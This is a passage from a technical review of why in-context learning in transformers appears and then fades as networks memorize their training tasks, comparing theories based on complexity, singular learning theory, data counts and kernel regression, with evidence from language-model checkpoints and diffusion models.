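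Compressed code size can also be a poor measure of complexity. In three classification experiments with 16-dimensional items, the two solutions had similar compressed sizes when the pool was small, yet the networks were strongly biased toward memorizing. To match this result, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing program by 5. Storing a few labels is apparently much easier for a transformer than learning the copying operation, as we would expect from the speed account.

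One earlier result is especially hard to explain with the formula. When Gibson and colleagues reduced the gradient to part of the induction head, the task threshold doubled, although the solutions' losses and program lengths stayed the same. The formula can match this shift only if its parameters are refitted.

The other is Nguyen and Reddy's threshold law. In their noise-free task both solutions can reach zero loss, so L_G − L_M is zero and only the complexity term remains. The threshold should then be the pool size at which C_M equals C_G, whatever the values of α, β and γ. The program for copying is the same length for a context of 400 items as for one of 100, so the threshold shouldn't depend on the context length N. In the experiments it grew as N^1.41. Wurgaft and colleagues' own task has noise in the items, which prevents the two losses from being equal, so this mismatch limits where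 their formula applies without contradicting their results.

They acknowledge that they don't explain how training would balance loss against complexity. They aimed to describe what a network should do if it were an ideal learner with certain limits, an approach they take from cognitive science. The formula is best regarded as an accurate summary of how networks behave after the plateau. Turnbull and Simon instead propose a kernel theory in which transience is a form of underfitting.

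### Measuring complexity from the weights

The size of a compressed Python program is only a rough guide to what a transformer finds simple. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) instead measures complexity from the weights of trained networks, using the local learning coefficient. This measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same function.

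The local learning coefficient, λ, is defined by the volume of the region of weights around a minimum where the loss is within ε of its value at that minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the formal definition, which restricts the region to a small ball so that λ applies to any local minimum, not only the best one.

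For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is a² + b². The weights with a loss below ε form a disk of radius √ε, whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just a², then b can take any value, and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that λ is half the number of weights if the data determine all of them, and that every direction the data leave free lowers λ.

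A solution with a small λ thus occupies a larger share of the possible weights, which matters to a Bayesian learner with limited data. After n examples, the learner prefers the solution with the smaller value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average loss. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalizes complexity. If memorizing is more accurate but more complex, the generalizing solution stays ahead as long as

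(log n)/n > (L_G − L_M)/(λ_M − λ_G)

With a loss gap of 0.01 and a complexity gap of 20, the preference switches after about 20,000 examples. If a larger pool halves the loss gap and doubles the complexity gap, it switches after about 91,000.

This resembles Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, but here the penalty grows slowly with the amount of data, and each example counts in full.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea by training two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on regression tasks, using pools of 1 to 32,768 tasks and an unlimited supply. Each pool contained all the tasks in the smaller ones, so they could compare all the networks on the same task. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorizing solution, those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between. For networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks,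 the loss on new tasks first fell toward ridge regression's during training and then rose again.

They also followed each network's predictions on 512 fixed sequences throughout training and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the predictions varied most. The second direction matched the difference between memorizing and ridge regression, although the analysis used neither. Networks trained on few tasks went straight to the memorizing solution. As the number of tasks grew, the networks' paths bent further toward ridge regression, until those above the threshold reached it and stayed there. The first two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, so they omit much of what changed.

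Estimating λ involved randomly varying the weights around their trained values and measuring how much the loss rose on average. The estimates mostly followed the theory. As the pool grew, memorizing networks became more complex, and the loss gap between them and ridge networks narrowed. The memorizing networks became more complex than the ridge networks at about the pool size where transience began.

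But the estimates stopped increasing above 32 tasks, although under the theory they should keep growing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have memorized only approximately. They couldn't check the theory's central assumption for the largest pools, because λ can only be measured in a trained network and no network memorized those pools.

A more basic difficulty is that gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. Carroll and colleagues propose that some similar but unknown principle governs training. If the Bayesian version applied exactly, networks would eventually switch from ridge regression to memorizing for every finite pool, since n grows faster than log n. Their networks above the threshold showed no sign of this. The cause could be limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, or a real difference between training and Bayesian inference,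 and their analysis didn't identify which.

### Counting the documents each solution needs

Both theories need measurements from trained networks, but Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated from the data alone how much of it each solution requires, without fitting any parameters.

Their task is the urn task in different terms. There are K topics, each a random set of probabilities for the V words in a vocabulary. To create a document, they choose a topic and draw N words from it independently. They train the network on M documents to predict each next word.

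The generalizing solution counts the words so far and adds one to each count. After n words, it gives a word the probability

(count + 1)/(n + V)

With a vocabulary of 32, the counting rule gives a word that has appeared 10 times among 96 words a probability of 11/128, or about 9%. The other solution, called specialized, stores all K topics and works out which one the document comes from. With 512 topics, identifying the topic takes only about log 512, or 6, words, while the counting rule needs roughly as many words as the vocabulary contains.

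A standard result in statistics says that estimating d numbers from MN words costs about d/(2MN) in extra loss per word. The K topics contain K(V − 1) free numbers, so the specialized solution costs roughly KV/(2MN). Cagnetta and Christensen proved this for an ideal Bayesian learner with a growing number of documents. The cost becomes small once the number of training words exceeds the number of unknown probabilities, which sets the scale

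M ≈ KV/N

For the generalizing solution, they assume that the network has to learn a V × V table that converts word counts into predictions. That costs about V²/(2MN). The solution is worth having once this cost is smaller than G, the average reduction in loss from using the context instead of treating all words as equally likely. This happens at about

M ≈ V²/(2NG)

The number of topics doesn't appear, because counting words works the same way however many topics there are.

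For V = 32, K = 512 and N = 128, the second formula gives 4/G documents. The exact expression for G gives about 0.23 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm), so the generalizing solution should appear after about 17 documents. The scale for the specialized solution is 128 documents. The network should generalize between these two points, and the interval widens as K grows. The generalizing solution comes first if K is greater than V/(2G), which is about 69 topics in this example.

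The figure of 128 documents is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Only about 113 of the 512 topics would appear in 128 random documents, so no learner could know the rest. The formula for the generalizing solution compares its penalty with its benefit, but the formula for the specialized one doesn't. If we make the same comparison for the specialized solution, knowing the topics improves on the counting rule by about 0.13 nats per word in this example, and the penalty for estimating them falls below 0.13 nats at roughly 500 documents, or about one per topic.

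In the topic model, longer documents lower the number of topics needed for the generalizing solution to come first, because every additional word provides information about the topic and so increases G. In the example, that number would fall from 69 toward 39 as documents became very long. Nguyen and Reddy found the opposite in the classification task, where longer contexts raised the threshold.

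### Tests in transformers

Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers with one attention head and an MLP on repeated passes through a fixed set of documents. For each combination of V, K, N and M, they searched for the network size and training settings that gave the lowest loss on new documents from the training topics. They then trained four networks and averaged the results.

The loss curves for different vocabularies and numbers of topics fell on a single line when plotted against MN/(KV), the number of training words per unknown probability. The remaining excess loss shrank in inverse proportion to the amount of data, as it does for the ideal learner. Documents of 128, 256 and 512 words gave the same curve.

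The loss on new topics first fell at a point that didn't depend on K, and rescaling the data by V²/G made the curves coincide. This supports the idea that the network learns a table with V² entries. The result is informative because the counting rule treats all words alike, so a learner that knew this in advance would need to estimate only a few numbers. The curves show each network at the moment when its loss on new topics was lowest, not at the end of its run. Measured instead at the moment when the loss on the training topics was lowest, the loss on new topics rose again once MN reached about KV.

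These are strong tests of how the amount of data required scales with V, K and N. They don't prove that transformers must behave this way, and Cagnetta and Christensen note that they haven't shown that their estimation argument applies to a trained transformer.

### Is transience inevitable?

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the specialized solution must replace in-context learning as the amount of data grows, unless limits on the network's parameters or on training prevent it. This follows for an ideal learner because it can identify the training topics from enough data, and the specialized solution predicts better on those topics.

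In real networks, the amount of data may not be the main limit on when the switch to specializing happens. Wurgaft and colleagues allowed 10 million training steps, or 640 million sequences, to observe the switch with 512 urns, 8 types of ball and sequences of 128 draws. The data scale KV/N for this pool is 32 sequences. Even if the true requirement were a hundred times higher, the network would have received enough data to specialize almost as soon as training began.

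Regression gives a similar result. A pool of 16,384 eight-dimensional tasks contains about 131,000 numbers. With 16 examples per sequence, the same kind of count gives about 8,200 sequences. Raventós and colleagues trained on 128 million, more than 15,000 times as many, and their network still behaved much like ridge regression. The count is rough, but the difference is so large that a shortage of data can't explain this behavior.

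A lack of data therefore explains why a network can't specialize very early, but not why it often takes so long to specialize afterward. The difference probably arises because Cagnetta and Christensen chose the best settings for each amount of data and kept training on the same documents for as long as it helped. Their theory predicts how many different documents a network needs, not how many steps it takes to learn from them, and they leave the course of training as an open problem. How fast each circuit develops and how much the network can store remain possible reasons for the delay.

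They also object to the word "memorizing". The specialized solution stores the topics rather than the training documents and works on any new document about those topics, so they regard it as a form of generalization within the training distribution. The objection is fair for urns, regression and Markov chains, where a network must infer a task from many noisy sequences before storing it. It applies less to Nguyen and Reddy's classification task, where the labels are random and there is nothing to learn about an item except its label.

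### A solvable model with a different kind of memorization

In Bai and Huang's model of regression, memorizing does mean fitting individual training examples. Each of their P training prompts (a context with a final question) has its own task, so adding a task always means adding a prompt. Cagnetta and Christensen, by contrast, could vary the number of topics and the number of documents separately.

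The network has a single layer with one head of linear attention and no MLP. For a given prompt, its prediction is a weighted sum of D(D + 1) quantities computed from the prompt, where D is the number of input dimensions and the weights are the only numbers that training changes. This is why training has an exact solution. In suitable combinations of the weights, each combination z starts at zero and follows

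z(t) = z_final(1 − e^(−rt))

The rate r depends on how much the training prompts vary in that direction and on how strongly large weights are penalized. Bai and Huang can therefore predict an individual network's training and test errors at any point in training, for a finite number of dimensions, examples and prompts.

In a network with D = 10 dimensions, contexts of 100 examples and 110 trainable weights, training on 10 prompts brought the training error almost to zero, but the error on new tasks rose. With 100 prompts, the error on new tasks fell steadily. In a simplified version with D² weights and no penalty, fewer than D² prompts leave some combinations of weights undetermined, and the network generalized only when it had more than D² prompts. Lu and colleagues' similar model needed only about D tasks to generalize, but each task could appear in many different sequences.

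The resemblance to the task threshold is therefore misleading. With too few prompts, the network overfits in the ordinary sense, finding weights that happen to give the right answers on those prompts. It doesn't learn a table of tasks that it could recognize in a new context, and like Lu and colleagues' model, it can't express the full memorizing solution.

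## The view that generalization is unfinished memorization

Turnbull and Simon argue that in linear regression, the generalizing solution is an early version of the memorizing one. The explanations so far treat the two as separate, even when they share parts. In Turnbull and Simon's account, a learner always moves toward memorizing the pool, but it learns the simplest parts of that solution first, and at that stage its predictions are almost the same as those of ridge regression. In-context learning can then appear and fade without the competing circuits described by Nguyen and Reddy and by Singh and colleagues.

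### A straight line through the memorizing solution

The earlier example with two slopes, +1 and −1, shows how this can happen. The noise variance is 0.25, and the context has four points at x = 1. Both predictors then depend only on m, the average of the four targets. The memorizing solution is

ŵ = tanh(16m)

This is a steep S-shaped curve, close to +1 for almost any positive m and close to −1 for almost any negative m.

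Now suppose a learner can fit only straight lines through zero, and trains on sequences from this pool. The slope of the best line is the average of m·w divided by the average of m². Since m is the true slope w plus noise with a variance of 0.25/4 = 0.0625, this ratio is 1/1.0625, or 0.94. The learner therefore predicts 0.94m, the same as ridge regression. On a new task with m = 0.5, it predicts 0.47, while the memorizing solution predicts 1.00. The learner generalizes even though it trained only on the pool, because it can fit only straight lines.

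Any pool with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 would give the same line. To turn the line into the S-shaped curve, the learner has to add higher powers of m, whose coefficients depend on finer details of the pool.

Turnbull and Simon prove a general version of this. If we replace the pool in the memorizing formula with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance (the variances of the slopes and the correlations between them), the formula becomes exactly ridge regression with the pool's mean and covariance. Everything else in the memorizing solution comes from the pool's higher-order statistics, such as skewness (third order) and kurtosis (fourth order). Turnbull and Simon measure these with cumulants, which leave out whatever the lower orders already determine. A Gaussian's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so when a pool is drawn from a Gaussian, its higher-order cumulants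 depend only on which tasks happened to be sampled.

### Why kernel regression learns simple components first

To find out which parts a learner acquires first, Turnbull and Simon use kernel regression, a method whose learning curve they can calculate. A kernel k(z, z′) is a fixed formula for how similar two inputs are. Here, each input z is a whole context together with the final question. The prediction for a new context is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training contexts:

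f(z) = Σₘ aₘ k(z, zₘ)

Training adjusts only the weights aₘ. This is equivalent to linear regression on a fixed, possibly infinite list of features, so the method can't develop new features or circuits as a transformer can.

Mathematically, a kernel divides any function into components, each with a number called an eigenvalue. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, found that the error shrinks faster for components with larger eigenvalues. In the version Turnbull and Simon use, the fraction of a component that the method has learned is about

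λ/(λ + ζ)

where λ is the component's eigenvalue and ζ shrinks as the amount of training data grows. When λ is ten times ζ, the fraction is 91%, and when λ is a tenth of ζ, it is 9%. Without a penalty on large weights, the fractions add up to the number of training sequences. Each fully learned component therefore uses up one sequence's worth of data, whether or not it helps with the task.

Turnbull and Simon consider kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. The components of these kernels are approximately polynomials in the numbers that make up the context. Components of higher degree have smaller eigenvalues, provided the kernel gives rapidly decreasing weight to higher degrees. They have not proved that their method for finding the components works in general, but its results closely matched components they computed numerically for several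 common kernels.

### The mean task, then ridge regression, then the pool

Only polynomials of odd degree help in this task. If we reverse the sign of every input and of the noise, the targets and the right answer change sign too, but a polynomial of even degree stays the same.

| Degree | Numbers multiplied together | Pool statistic that first matters | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
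| 1 | The new input | Mean | Uses the pool's average task |
| 3 | The new input, and the input and target of one example | Covariance | Estimates the task from the context |
| 5 | The new input and two such examples | Skewness | Starts to favor tasks in the pool |
| 7 | The new input and three such examples | Fourth order | Favors them more precisely |

For inputs with a variance of 1, the solution up to degree three estimates the slopes as

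ŵ = w̄ + (Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ − N w̄)/(N + D + 1)

where w̄ is the pool's average task, N is the number of examples and D is the number of slopes. The sum is the same rough estimate that Lu and colleagues' linear attention model uses. Letey explains why it works. Each yᵢ is approximately w·xᵢ, so yᵢxᵢ is approximately xᵢxᵢᵀw, and over many examples the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ average out to the identity.

On average, this estimate moves from the pool's mean toward the true task by a fraction

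N/(N + D + 1)

The fraction is 0.63 with 15 examples and 8 slopes, and 0.96 with 96 examples and 3 slopes. Noise in the targets, which the formula ignores, lowers it further. The estimate falls short because the inputs in a short context are never spread perfectly evenly. Ridge regression corrects for this by inverting a matrix built from the inputs, which a degree-three polynomial can't do.

Part of the correction comes at degree five. It adds a further fraction of

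N(D + 1)/((N + D + 1)(N + D + 3))

or 0.22 for 15 examples and 8 slopes, bringing the total to about 0.84. But the first terms that memorize the pool also have degree five, and with an ordinary pool the kernel learns them before the correction. Kernel regression therefore starts memorizing before it has fully reached ridge regression. Transformers can get closer to ridge. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks able to learn features often acquire the correction earlier when the pool has little skewness.

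Learning the degree-three term takes about N²D²/2 training sequences. A context contains roughly ND numbers, which form about N²D²/2 pairwise products. These products are useless here, but they have larger eigenvalues than the degree-three term, so the kernel has to fit them first. With N = 15 examples and D = 8 slopes, that takes about 7,200 sequences. Doubling the context length quadruples that number.

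### Transience without circuits

Exact kernel regression becomes impractical on large datasets because it requires solving a system with one equation per training sequence. Turnbull and Simon could run it on up to 50,000 sequences, and in that range the errors matched their calculated curves. They would have needed more sequences to observe the return to memorization.

They trained random-feature networks, which have two layers. The first layer is random and frozen, so training changes only the output weights. A wide enough network of this kind approximates kernel regression. In one experiment, the pool had 8 tasks with 4 slopes each, and each context had 5 examples. The network's error on novel tasks fell below the memorizing solution's after between 100,000 and a million sequences. The error was lowest when the network had fully learned the degree-three term. After about 10 million sequences,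 the network began to learn a degree-five term, and the error rose again.

This is good evidence that transience doesn't require competing circuits, since the network could not form any. It is weaker evidence about ordinary kernels, because Turnbull and Simon designed this one for the task. They removed the even-degree terms and made every prediction proportional to the new input, which leaves far fewer useless components to fit. They expect standard kernels to behave the same way given enough data.

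In another experiment, they trained a random-feature network on only four tasks with three slopes each. They adjusted the tasks to have a mean of exactly zero and the same variance in every direction, and used contexts of 96 examples. The network began to fit the degree-three term after about a million sequences and then generalized almost perfectly. It had not started to memorize the four tasks when the run ended after nearly a billion sequences, although according to the theory it eventually would.

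The result shows that a few tasks can be enough for generalization if they cover every direction evenly. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that a model with linear attention needs only about as many tasks as there are dimensions. However, four tasks that meet these conditions must form the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which is strongly skewed, so the result doesn't show that a pool has to look Gaussian to prevent memorization.

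The long context probably matters more. With 96 examples for three slopes and little noise, ridge regression is already so accurate that memorizing could lower its error by only about 0.0016, compared with a target variance of about 1. The coefficients of the memorizing terms also shrink in proportion to 1/N. Turnbull and Simon ran this experiment only once.

### Does the number of tasks matter, or their statistics?

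The theory changes the interpretation of the task threshold. Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how Gaussian the task pool is, and that the number of tasks matters only because larger pools tend to be more Gaussian. In a pool of K tasks drawn from a Gaussian, each entry of the mean, covariance and higher-order statistics typically differs from the Gaussian's by an amount proportional to 1/√K, so a pool four times as large is about twice as close to Gaussian by this measure.

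They first tested this by training random-feature networks on pools of 1 to 1,024 tasks, with 8 slopes and 15 examples. With up to about 4 tasks, the networks' error on novel tasks was similar to the memorizing solution's. As the pool grew from there to about 64 tasks, the error moved toward ridge regression's. The curve resembles the one Wurgaft and colleagues found for transformers in every setting they tried.

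But the resemblance is less informative than it looks, because Turnbull and Simon saved computing time by stopping each run once its error on novel tasks was within 0.01 of the value predicted for the best degree-three solution. Reaching the degree-five terms would have taken at least a hundred times as much data. The experiment therefore shows that the degree-three solution improves as the pool's mean and covariance become more accurate, but not which pools a network would memorize if trained for longer.

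A better test used 12-layer transformers, which can learn features. Each trained for 300,000 steps on a pool of 256 tasks, with 8 slopes per task. Because 256 tasks is well below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues measured, a transformer trained on an ordinary pool of this size should eventually memorize it. Turnbull and Simon gave every pool a mean of exactly zero, equal variances and no correlations between slopes, then changed the higher-order statistics. To remove the skewness, they built pools from 128 tasks and their exact opposites. They also adjusted these tasks to reduce the fourth-order statistics or nearly eliminate them.

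| Pool of 256 tasks | Size of third-order statistics | Size of fourth-order statistics | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian draws | About 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | Generalizes, then memorizes |
| Opposite pairs, fourth order reduced | 0 | 2.4 | Memorizes later |
| Opposite pairs, fourth order removed | 0 | At most 0.002 | Still generalizes at the end |

All the networks first approached ridge regression. The three pools were equally large, so the number of tasks can't explain why the networks then behaved differently. The memorizing solutions for the three pools also had similar errors on novel tasks, so small differences between these solutions don't explain when memorization began.

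The comparison with random draws changes two things at once, because only the random pool has skewness. Comparing the two symmetric pools avoids this problem and supports the claim that fourth-order statistics affect when memorization begins. A symmetric pool with its original fourth-order statistics would have been a useful control. The run was also fairly short, at about 19 million sequences, and Turnbull and Simon expect the last network to memorize much later, from even higher-order statistics.

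The result is hard to explain with Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, which predicts when transience occurs from a loss gap and the length of a program. A table of 256 tasks is the same length for every pool, or possibly shorter for the symmetric pools, because half of their tasks are the other half with the signs reversed. On that basis, the network should have memorized the symmetric pools at least as early as the random one, but it memorized them later or not at all.

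The speed account is easier to reconcile with the result, because it requires only that memorization take longer for some pools than for others of the same size. In Nguyen and Reddy's law, memorization time is a function of the number of items, which is reasonable when the items are random and unrelated. In regression, memorization time would also have to depend on the pool's statistics.

### What fixed features cannot do

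Turnbull and Simon also conclude that in-context learning doesn't require feature learning, although they accept that feature learning makes it more efficient. Other studies had already shown that in-context learning doesn't require attention. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context*, found that plain MLPs learned regression and classification tasks in context about as well as transformers given the same compute. These MLPs could learn features, so the result concerns the need for attention circuits, such as induction heads, rather than the need for feature learning.

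Attention seems to help networks use longer contexts. According to *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning* (2024), transformers improve both with more training tasks and with more examples in the context, but standard MLPs improve only with more tasks.

Fixed features can also be a disadvantage when the tasks are nonlinear. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compared two simple attention models on tasks where the target is a nonlinear function of the input's position along one hidden direction. One model computed 559 fixed nonlinear features of each 32-dimensional input before applying attention. The other applied attention to the raw inputs and then learned a nonlinear function of the result.

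Both models trained on 24 tasks and 1.2 million sequences. The target variance was 1.

| Model | Error on the pool's tasks | Error on novel tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | 0.037 | 0.657 |
| Learned nonlinear function | 0.046 | 0.354 |

The model with fixed features memorized slightly better but generalized much worse, and Gu and colleagues calculate that unlimited training data would not close the gap. A likely reason is that 24 tasks cover very little of a 559-dimensional feature space. Fixed features also require far more data, because the number of sequences needed grows as 559² instead of 32². With a larger pool, the advantage in memorization disappeared. So fixed features may be enough for in-context linear regression, but the number of tasks and amount of data they require can grow quickly as the functions become more complicated.

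The idea that networks start with simple solutions doesn't depend on fixed features. In *Simplicity Bias in Attention*, Pari, Duggal and colleagues (2026) trained a form of attention that could behave like linear attention or approximate standard softmax attention. On in-context regression, it did better when it started as linear attention, although it could express the same functions from either starting point. This supports the view that training dynamics can favor simple solutions, but it doesn't show that transformers learn polynomial terms in order of degree.

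### Where the two views disagree

Turnbull and Simon's theory covers linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and they don't try to prove that it applies beyond that setting. The strongest evidence for competing circuits comes from other tasks, where researchers traced the circuits or changed how fast they developed. Much of the apparent conflict may therefore come from differences between the tasks.

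Generalizing does not seem to be unfinished memorizing in Nguyen and Reddy's classification task, for example, because finding a matching item in the context is not a simplified version of recalling a stored label.

The two views also differ on whether memorizing can prevent generalizing. In kernel regression, how much of a component the method learns depends on that component's eigenvalue and the amount of data, not on how much error the other components have already removed. A pool that covers every direction should therefore always produce a generalizing stage, though a short one if the eigenvalues are close together. But in the classification task, networks trained on small pools memorized without ever learning to copy from the context. In the Markov-chain task, such networks first generalized crudely, by predicting from how often each state had occurred, but then memorized without ever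 learning to count transitions.

In those tasks, networks trained near the task threshold learned different solutions depending on their random starting weights. Kernel regression has only one solution for a given dataset, so it can't produce this variation.

Gibson and colleagues' experiment with the reduced gradient is further evidence that the solutions are separate. Slowing the induction head did not slow the early form of memorization, which relies on how often each state occurs. If counting transitions were a necessary step toward memorizing, slowing it should have slowed memorization too. Regression could still be different, because its memorizing solution includes the degree-three term.

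They also make different predictions about very long training. A kernel with unlimited features eventually memorizes any finite pool, but Gibson and colleagues estimate that their network would never memorize pools of more than about 7,000 chains. These findings are compatible if a real network runs out of capacity before it can represent the higher-order terms. Gibson and colleagues describe the return to memorization as a form of overfitting, which is close to Turnbull and Simon's view that the generalizing stage is underfitting.

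Even if generalization is called "underfitting", a model that memorizes better can also generalize better. *In-Context Benign Overfitting* describes larger models that memorize their training tasks more accurately and also do better on novel ones. This is consistent with Turnbull and Simon's trade-off, which concerns successive stages in the training of one model.

Both views could be right about the same network. The polynomial theory describes the order in which a network's predictions change, while circuit tracing identifies the parts that produce them. A transformer could use one circuit to estimate the slopes and another to adjust the estimates toward the pool's tasks. Bernstein and colleagues' edited regression network fits this account, because removing some of what one MLP had learned restored part of the network's performance on novel tasks. But that result would also fit two complete,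 competing solutions.

Slowing the part of a regression transformer that estimates the slopes from the context would help separate these possibilities. If memorizing builds on that estimate, memorizing should slow down too. If the two solutions compete, memorizing should be as fast as usual or faster, and more pools should end up memorized. Another test would be to build pools of Markov chains that are equally large but differ in their higher-order statistics, and see whether the threshold of 94 chains moves.

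## Evidence from language models, image generators and people

The evidence for the speed account comes mainly from small transformers trained on artificial tasks. To test it directly in a larger model, researchers would have to vary the number of tasks, or change how fast the model learns one solution without changing how much it can store, as Gibson and colleagues did with Markov chains. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 follow language models through pretraining, their initial training on text, but none makes either change.

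### Why language models are hard to test

Nobody can count the tasks in natural text, so no task threshold can be measured there. A sentence about the capital of France could be an example of a stored fact, a grammatical pattern or a type of document, and each choice would give a different number of tasks, K.

It is also hard to be certain that a task is new to a model. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, point out that even when the training text is public, there is too much of it to rule out that it contains a test question or something very similar. They cite a survey that found contamination of 1% to 45% in widely used benchmarks.

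Memorizing and learning in context also overlap. According to *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), a language model can plausibly use both in one prediction, by storing which words tend to follow which and using the context to decide how much each earlier word should count.

Researchers also define memorization and generalization differently. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) counts a training passage as memorized once its loss becomes low and stays low, and measures generalization by scores on mathematics, coding and question-answering benchmarks. A model can improve on both measures without any competition between two ways of making the same prediction.

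### What pretraining checkpoints show

Niu and colleagues avoided contamination by building tests from random tokens. In one test, the model sees ten random tokens and a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first ten again, and must produce the target. They ran this test on checkpoints of the Pythia models. The largest, with 12 billion parameters (weights), could hardly copy at training step 512 but had begun to by step 1,000 of 143,000. They think this is the phase in which Olsson's group saw induction heads form.

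The models learned to copy common tokens first and rare ones later. The correlation between a token's rarity and the models' errors was about 0.95 when copying first appeared. It fell to about 0.7 by step 20,000 and stayed there. A model with a fully general copying rule would treat all tokens alike, so even copying depends partly on the statistics of the training text.

Copying also lasted through training, and the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters still did it with about 99% accuracy at the end. Anand and colleagues found that a different in-context ability faded in the same model. However, they tested it with random vectors the model had never seen, whereas Niu and colleagues tested copying with ordinary tokens in a random order.

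Memorization develops over roughly the same period. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of Pythia's word-for-word memorization happens before step 20,000, and a good deal of it before step 10,000, when the model's score on a grammar test first levels off. This timing is weak evidence for or against the speed account, because reciting a passage and copying random tokens are responses to different inputs, and learning one need not remove the error that drives learning of the other.

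*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compares several in-context abilities in two OLMo-2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using thirty prompts per condition. Both models could copy a repeated label at their first checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens for the smaller model and 42 billion for the larger. Finding the label that belongs to an item's class came last. The larger model could do it by 630 billion tokens, with 67% accuracy, while the smaller one still couldn't after 4 trillion. The smaller model may lack the capacity or may learn too slowly, and the comparison can't show which.

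*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, by Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), comes closest to testing the competition between memorization and in-context learning. They tested checkpoints of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 models on examples with flipped labels, such as positive film reviews labeled "negative". During training, the models repeatedly switched between following the examples and relying on memorized associations, whereas in small transformers in-context learning usually fades once and gradually.

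The largest swing they describe came from a different test, where the answers to a series of arithmetic problems are 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the last problem breaks the pattern. The larger model solved 81% of these last problems after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. However, continuing the pattern and doing the arithmetic both use the input, so this swing isn't a switch between memorization and in-context learning.

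Ordinary measurement noise doesn't seem to explain the switching. The models' scores on ten standard datasets were stable, a single extra training step barely changed their behavior, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't eliminate them. Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits compete for limited capacity and that the most recent training data may determine which one dominates. In a preliminary experiment, they selected data from periods of the original run that had favored one behavior on the arithmetic test, and further training on that data made the behavior stable.

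This is evidence that recent data plays a role, but it doesn't single out capacity as a cause. The larger model generalized more often, as expected if capacity matters, but larger models also tend to learn faster, which could explain the same result.

### Two learning times in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images, are easier to study because researchers can count the training images. During training, the network learns to remove random noise added to images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

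As in linear regression, there is an exact formula for the solution with the lowest training loss. Given a noisy image x, it estimates the clean image as

â = Σᵢ pᵢ aᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp( −‖x − s·aᵢ‖² / 2Δ )

The aᵢ are the training images, s is the factor by which the noising process shrinks an image, and Δ is the variance of the noise. The formula has the same form as the memorizing solution in regression, with stored images in place of stored tasks. The number of training images, n, corresponds to K, and noisy versions of one image correspond to sequences from one task. A network that reached this solution would only reproduce its training images, but diffusion models routinely generate new ones.

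Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when each ability appears. They trained networks on 128 to 32,768 small grayscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as memorized if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. In their main network, with 4 million parameters, image quality leveled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images. Memorization began after about 300n steps. These rules give the following times:

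| Training images | Good new images | Memorization begins |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 100,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
| 1,024 | 100,000 steps | 307,000 steps |
| 8,192 | 100,000 steps | 2.5 million steps |
| 32,768 | 100,000 steps | 9.8 million steps |

When trained on more than about 333 images, the network goes through a period when it generates good new faces but has not yet memorized any training images. A lack of capacity can't explain this period, because the same network memorizes later in training.

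Making the network wider shortened both times in the same proportion, so the size at which the two times are equal hardly changed as the network grew from 1 to 16 million parameters. In the Markov-chain task, by contrast, a network four times as wide had a task threshold 16 times as high.

Capacity still matters for very large datasets. Beyond a size n*, the network can't represent the memorizing solution, so it doesn't memorize, however long it trains. George, Veiga and Macris showed this earlier for random-feature networks, where n* equals the number of random features. Bonnaire and colleagues did not measure n* for the face networks, but infer it from how the boundary of memorization moves to larger datasets as training continues. The dataset size at which the two times are equal thus resembles the first threshold in the Markov-chain task, at about 94 chains, and n* resembles the second,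 at about 7,000.

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) independently found that memorization time grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Its networks were much larger, including one with about 500 million parameters trained on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 color images. By the end of training, the share of that network's generated images that were copies of training images ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones.

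They also trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces and generated images from both, starting from the same noise. The generated faces were nearly identical until memorization began, and then each network's faces became more like its own training images. Before memorization, what the networks had learned hardly depended on which faces they were trained on.

The same proportionality held for text when Favero and colleagues trained a 165-million-parameter transformer to fill in hidden characters in sets of 64 to 1,024 short Wikipedia passages. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to training a language model, although its largest training set had only about 262,000 characters.

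### Why memorization time grows with the dataset

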